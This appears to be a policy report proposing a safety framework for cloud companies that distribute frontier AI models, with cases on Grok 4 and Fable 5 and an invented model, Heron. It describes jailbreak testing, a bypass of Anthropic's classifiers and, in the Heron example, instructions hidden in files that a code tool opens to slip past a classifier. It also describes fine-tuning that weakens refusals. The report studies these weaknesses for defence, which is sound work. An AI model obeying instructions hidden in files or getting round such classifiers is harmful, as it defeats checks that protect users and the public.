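A cloud company could leave testing of the model's underlying abilities to others and test only how its own version differs from the one the developer tested. The simplest way is to run the same attacks on both. If 10 of 500 attacks succeed on the developer's service and 30 of 500 succeed on the cloud company's, the platform has probably weakened the safeguards. If the rates are similar, the developer's results are a better guide to the platform, at least for those attacks. The cloud company would then repeat the comparison with its tools and memory switched on. A Frontier Model Forum report on safeguards supports the general idea, since it describes efforts to estimate the remaining risk from how controls work together as well as individually.

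A test of the whole service suits a cloud company best, because the company can run it more easily than anyone else and needs neither the model's weights nor a helpful-only version. In the Grok case, it could have measured how far Microsoft's filter and safety message made up for the model's weak refusals. For Astra, it would have shown that Bedrock keeps only flagged requests. For Kimi K3, it would have shown whether anything on the platform was designed to stop cyberattacks.

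A test limited to the cloud company's own features would probably have missed the bypass of Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers got past Anthropic's safeguards, not a feature of Bedrock. Before launch, the cloud company should therefore attack the whole service as customers will receive it, including the developer's safeguards. Amazon did something similar in June, but after the launch.

For closed models such as Claude and GPT, this test is the best use of a cloud company's effort, provided the developer shares its threshold results and an independent party has checked them. A full threshold test by each cloud company would cost far more, and it could not rule out a dangerous ability without a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the developer won't share its results, the cloud company can decline to list the model.

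Open-weight models need different treatment because the cloud company has enough access to run a full threshold test, and the developer may have published no test results. A full test by the cloud companies is worth the cost for biological and chemical weapons, where the gap in public evidence is largest. Because the companies can all download the same weights, they could pay for one test between them.

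## What a framework for distributors would contain

A distributor that tests its service before launch still has to decide which models to offer, who watches for misuse and when to stop selling. Researchers and companies have proposed rules on some of these points since 2023. Most of these proposals were meant for other kinds of host, such as companies that rent out computing power and websites where anyone can upload a model.

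### What others have asked of hosts

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power take on a role like the one banks have in preventing money laundering. These companies would protect AI models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify that customers follow the rules, and cut off those who don't. They might, for example, refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence. The paper's definition of these companies excludes services that offer ready-made models, and so excludes much of what Bedrock and Foundry sell, but Heim and colleagues wrote that the same duties could help if governments wanted to regulate such services.

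Their main example was a 2023 US executive order that called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When the government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent its order to Anthropic and did not use the cloud companies as enforcers. But the idea of checking customers has survived. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for wider identity checks in proportion to the risk.

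Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied hosts that let users upload models, including Hugging Face and GitHub. These hosts generally preferred to make a troublesome model harder to use rather than remove it. In 2022, for example, Hugging Face considered switching off the demo and one-click deployment for a model trained on hateful forum posts, before it blocked access completely. Gorwa and Veale suggested that hosts publish a standard "evidence pack", a template for what to submit to show that a model is harmful. They also wanted outsiders to help analyse models, since no host could check every model for every harm. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent today is probably Anthropic's reporting channel for jailbreaks, which is run by a developer rather than a host.

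Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has written a more detailed list of duties for hosts. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub and describes 15 measures. Hosts could review a model's documentation, including for evidence of proper testing. They should also set up a channel for reporting incidents, act against users who break the rules, and decide in advance when to stop hosting a model. If they run a model for customers, they should monitor its use directly. The list assigns safety testing to developers and to companies that adapt models or build applications, but not to hosts.

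Hosts also appear in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), though the first version, published a year earlier, was written for developers. The follow-up has again concentrated on developers. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes an assessment of how developers share information about usage and incidents. The assessment found that several leading organisations were working out what to share, and the rest were slow to share anything.

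OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to require developers, companies that host and run models, companies that deploy them, and users to secure the systems they control. A host could meet this cybersecurity duty without checking what a model can do. Microsoft's December paper calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, as well as internal tests by "the companies building AI" and assessments by outside experts. This list doesn't include companies that only sell the model.

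No company that only distributes models appears to have published a capability-threshold framework. All twelve companies on METR's list develop models. A framework for distributors would therefore have to combine these proposals with what Microsoft, Amazon and their partners already do.

### The parts and their owners

The table divides such a framework into eleven parts. Anything marked "Inference" goes beyond published proposals and current practice and is based on the six cases.

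| Part | Trigger | Owner | Evidence that it was done | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing rule | A developer offers a model | Distributor's risk officer | Signed record of the model's class and the decision | Anthropic's rules for Covered Models; classes for unrated models are an inference |
| Evidence file | The model is above the lowest class | Developer supplies it; risk officer checks it | Dated file with an outside evaluator's opinion | Partnership on AI; most of the contents are an inference |
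| Safeguard check | Before launch and before each new version | Distributor's red team | Results of the same attacks on both companies' services | Microsoft's review of Grok, Amazon's test of Fable 5; the comparison is an inference |
| Fresh review | The platform adds tools, memory or fine-tuning, or changes a filter | Team making the change | New results, dated before the change | Microsoft's rule for its own models; use on partner models is an inference |
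| Staged access | The model is in the top class | Risk officer | Dates and conditions of each stage | Microsoft's releases of Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra; Gorwa and Veale |
| Monitoring split | Before the contract is signed | Both companies | Published list of who stores, reviews and investigates | Anthropic, Partnership on AI; sharing alerts between clouds is an inference |
| Reporting route and severity scale | Someone reports a jailbreak or misuse | Distributor's incident team, with the developer | Log with times and a severity score | Partnership on AI, Anthropic; deadlines are an inference |
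| Suspension | A high severity score, or a safeguard stops working | Risk officer | Written order, and a new test before access returns | Partnership on AI; the link to severity is an inference |
| Open-weight rule | Anyone can download the weights | All large hosts together | Shared threshold test; the same filter on every listing | Inference |
| Separation of testers | Always | Distributor's board | Reporting lines; outside confirmation of serious findings | Inference |
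| Publication | A listing, change or suspension | Risk officer | Dated public page for each model | Partnership on AI, Microsoft's Grok cards; a pass mark set in advance is an inference |

### Deciding what to list

The listing rule would start from the developer's own rating. The distributor would sort ratings into a few classes, because OpenAI's Critical rating and Anthropic's Covered Model label have different definitions. Both could go into a top class with the strictest conditions.

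METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies, so some developers have no rating for a distributor to use. With an ordinary API account, the distributor could test their models on general benchmarks like the ones Microsoft uses to screen its own models. It would then put each model in the same class as rated models with similar scores.

For any model above the lowest class, the developer would supply an evidence file. It would contain the threshold test results, the exact model version and safeguards tested, the elicitation methods, known jailbreaks, and the filters the host must run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's use of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. A safety case could form the core of the file.

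The distributor can't verify most of the file from its own records, even if the developer ran the tests on the distributor's machines. Heim and colleagues point out that a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses, but would have to see the customer's code and data to confirm that the customer ran a particular evaluation. The file therefore needs an opinion from an outside evaluator who has examined the tests.

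Partnership on AI warns that reviewing models before upload could turn a host from a neutral platform into a publisher. This is a serious concern for a website where anyone can upload a model, but it matters less for Microsoft and Amazon, which choose, sign contracts for and advertise their partner models.

### Checking the service

The red team would attack the service as customers will receive it and compare the results with those from the developer's own service. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, from ransomware to exploit development, and a list like this could supply the test requests. The team should include harmless requests too, because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers both kinds of request, using four public evaluations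 and one that the firm developed.

Outside results can show whether the red team's figures are plausible. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers the chemical-misuse safeguards of 54 models and estimates a 1.4% chance that a single attempt breaks those of GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, so a distributor would have to ask Gray Swan to run them on the distributor's platform.

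The distributor also needs a minimum set of defences that applies to every model, however its developer rates it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes one made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

The red team would repeat its check whenever the platform changes in a way that could weaken the safeguards, including after any fine-tuning, however small. If customers do the fine-tuning, the distributor can't test every resulting model. But it can fine-tune the model on some harmless examples to see whether it still refuses harmful requests, and screen customers' training data for dangerous material.

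### Access, monitoring and incidents

A distributor can release a model in the top class to verified customers first. Gorwa and Veale describe an early example, in which Hugging Face gave access to some of Meta's Llama 2 models only to people on an approved list of email addresses. They criticise forms that ask for contact details nobody checks as "friction theatre". Restricting the first stage does little unless the distributor confirms who its customers are.

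The contract would specify which company stores prompts and answers, which company's staff read flagged conversations, and which company investigates. Each company would have to tell the other when it suspends a customer for serious misuse, which would make it harder for an attacker to move between clouds. Customers should be able to read these terms before launch.

A distributor could use the severity scale that Anthropic drafted, or the Frontier Model Forum's later one, to decide how to respond to each jailbreak report. An informational finding might need only an ordinary fix. The distributor might limit the model to verified customers if the score is high, and stop serving it if the score is critical, until the developer has a working defence. The risk officer should be able to act on a provisional score, because it takes time to try a jailbreak on harder targets. Anthropic has promised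 to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and said in June that it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. A distributor needs its own contact for reports and a deadline for passing them on.

An open-weight model may come without an evidence file, and its developer can't help after an incident. The large hosts would therefore share the cost of one threshold test and put the same filter for weapons and cyberattacks on every listing. If the test found a dangerous ability, they would all wait a few weeks after the model's release before offering it. An agreement among competitors to delay a product could break competition law, so a government might have to organise it.

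Testers also need some protection from the rest of the company. The headline of Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) described Amazon as "Investor, Cloud Host, Now Regulator". Amazon can't easily give up the first two roles, but it could have its testers report to someone who runs neither cloud sales nor the Nova models, and it could ask an outside evaluator to reproduce any finding that might lead to a suspension.

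The public page for each model would give the version and settings tested, the date, the result and the pass mark. The distributor should publish good results as well as bad ones. Otherwise customers can't tell a model that passed from one that nobody tested, which is the problem with Microsoft's card for Grok 4.6.

### A partner model from offer to incident

In this invented example, a developer called Northlake offers its new model, Heron, to a cloud company eight weeks before release. Northlake rates Heron as highly capable at cyberattacks but below its threshold for biological weapons. The cloud company's risk officer puts Heron in the top class because of the cyber rating.

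Northlake sends its evidence file. The outside evaluator notices that a content filter was on during the biology tests, so the low scores may reflect blocked answers. Northlake repeats the tests without the filter. The scores rise a little but stay below the threshold, and the evaluator signs the file.

The cloud company's red team then makes 400 attacks on Northlake's own service, and 8 of them succeed. The same attacks succeed 9 times on the cloud version. When the team switches on the cloud company's tool for running code, 26 succeed:

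| Service | Successful attacks | Success rate | Gap to Northlake's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northlake's own | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | – |
| Cloud version | 9 of 400 | 2.25% | 0.25 points |
| Cloud version with the code tool | 26 of 400 | 6.5% | 4.5 points |
| The same after a repair | 10 of 400 | 2.5% | 0.5 points |

The cloud company had said in advance that it would accept a gap of up to two percentage points. With 400 attacks on each service and true success rates of about 2%, chance alone would produce a larger gap only about one time in twenty. The code tool has therefore almost certainly weakened the safeguards. The engineers find that Northlake's classifier reads the customer's messages but not the files that the tool opens, so an attacker can hide instructions in a file. After they send the files through the classifier too, Heron passes.

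On release day, the cloud company offers Heron to 200 verified customers. It stores their traffic for 30 days, and its own staff review what the classifier flags. After four weeks without serious misuse, it opens the model to everyone.

In the fifth month, the cloud company wants to let customers fine-tune Heron. The red team fine-tunes a copy on 500 harmless examples and repeats the 400 attacks, and 60 succeed. The risk officer allows fine-tuning only for verified customers and requires an extra filter.

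Two months later, an independent researcher uses the cloud company's evidence template to report a jailbreak. The incident team reproduces it in six hours and tells Northlake the same day. The team also tries the researcher's examples on other models in the catalogue, and none of them can find the same software flaws. The jailbreak works on several types of target too, so its provisional score is high.

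The risk officer limits Heron to verified customers while Northlake warns the other cloud companies. A search of the stored traffic finds two accounts that used similar prompts. One belongs to a security firm with permission to attack the systems it was testing, and the cloud company suspends the other. Nine days later, Northlake delivers a new classifier. The red team repeats the original attacks and the new jailbreak, and then the risk officer restores access and publishes a report on the incident.

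These rules have protected only Northlake's customers and the people those customers might have attacked. If another cloud provider ignored Northlake's warning, the suspended customer could open an account there and continue.

### Grok 4 and Fable 5 under the same rules

Under such a framework, Grok 4 would probably have reached Azure at about the same time, since Microsoft delayed and tested it anyway. But Microsoft was alarmed by the chatbot's pro-Hitler posts, which a listing rule based only on capability thresholds would not have caught. The safeguard check would have had to cover ordinary harmful content as well.

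A framework would mainly have changed what Microsoft had to decide and publish. Microsoft would have set a pass mark before testing and reported the results with and without its content filter, so customers could judge what the delay had achieved. It would also have reviewed the two versions of Grok 4 Fast before selling them, instead of offering them while the larger model was still delayed. If Grok 4 needed the filter to pass, Microsoft would have had to require it from the start.

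xAI's evidence file would have been a weak point. If xAI had based it on a threshold that measures refusals, the file would have told Microsoft little about what Grok 4 could do once someone got past them. Microsoft would have had to ask for more or class the model by its general abilities.

For Fable 5, early access would have made the biggest difference. If Amazon's researchers had received the finished model with its safeguards a month earlier, they might well have found their bypass before any customer had access. Anthropic had an improved classifier ready within three weeks of the report, so it might have fixed the problem before launch. Amazon could not have counted on this, because its researchers might have tried different attacks.

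If the bypass had been discovered only after launch, Amazon would have reproduced it on other models in its catalogue before deciding how to respond. It would have found, as Anthropic later did, that weaker models could do the same things, and the score on the draft scale would have been zero. Amazon could still reasonably have restricted access to verified customers for a short time while someone tried harder targets. Its report to the government could then have included the comparison from the start.

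That might have calmed the officials, but no agreement between two companies could have stopped them from issuing the export order. If Anthropic and Amazon had already agreed on suspension terms, they could at least have offered the government a partial restriction they had planned and tested.

Customers would also have known before launch that using Fable 5 on Bedrock meant sharing data with Anthropic. Some might have objected early enough for AWS to introduce its own review in June instead of September.

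### When the developer's rating is wrong

Most of these parts depend on the developer's rating, so the most serious objection to the framework is that it would repeat the developer's mistakes. If Northlake's testers had failed to draw out Heron's hacking ability, the cloud company might have put the model in a lower class, with fewer questions and no staged release. Developers would also have a reason to underrate their models, because a lower rating would mean a faster listing.

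The ratings are not reliable enough to dismiss this concern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits" and clear decision authority. The outside opinion in the evidence file helps if the evaluator has good access and the developer can't choose a lenient one.

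A distributor can also make spot checks. These work well for safeguards because the distributor can attack the service exactly as customers receive it. FAR.AI found large differences between four developers' safeguards this way. A spot check could therefore expose a developer that had exaggerated how hard its model was to jailbreak.

Spot checks are much worse at catching underestimated abilities. If a model with a low cyber rating completes a difficult attack, the rating is wrong, but a failure is only weak evidence that the rating is right. Suppose developers rate 10 models in every 100 too low, and a spot check catches 4 of them with no false alarms. Of the 96 models that pass, 6 still have the wrong rating, so a pass reduces the chance that a rating is too low only from 10% to about 6%. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be the hardest to find, because two rounds of testing missed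 them.

Classifying models by their general abilities would catch some of these mistakes. If a model performs as well as others in the top class but has a much lower rating, the distributor can keep it in the top class until the developer explains the difference. This would miss a specialised model with unusual knowledge of pathogens and ordinary scores elsewhere.

The contract could also let the distributor choose a few lower-rated models at random each year for a full threshold test by an outside evaluator, using a helpful-only version supplied by the developer. Developers that rated a model too low would then risk being caught, and the distributor would learn how often the ratings were wrong. A developer might refuse these terms and sell through another cloud, so the terms would work best if Amazon, Google and Microsoft all insisted on them.
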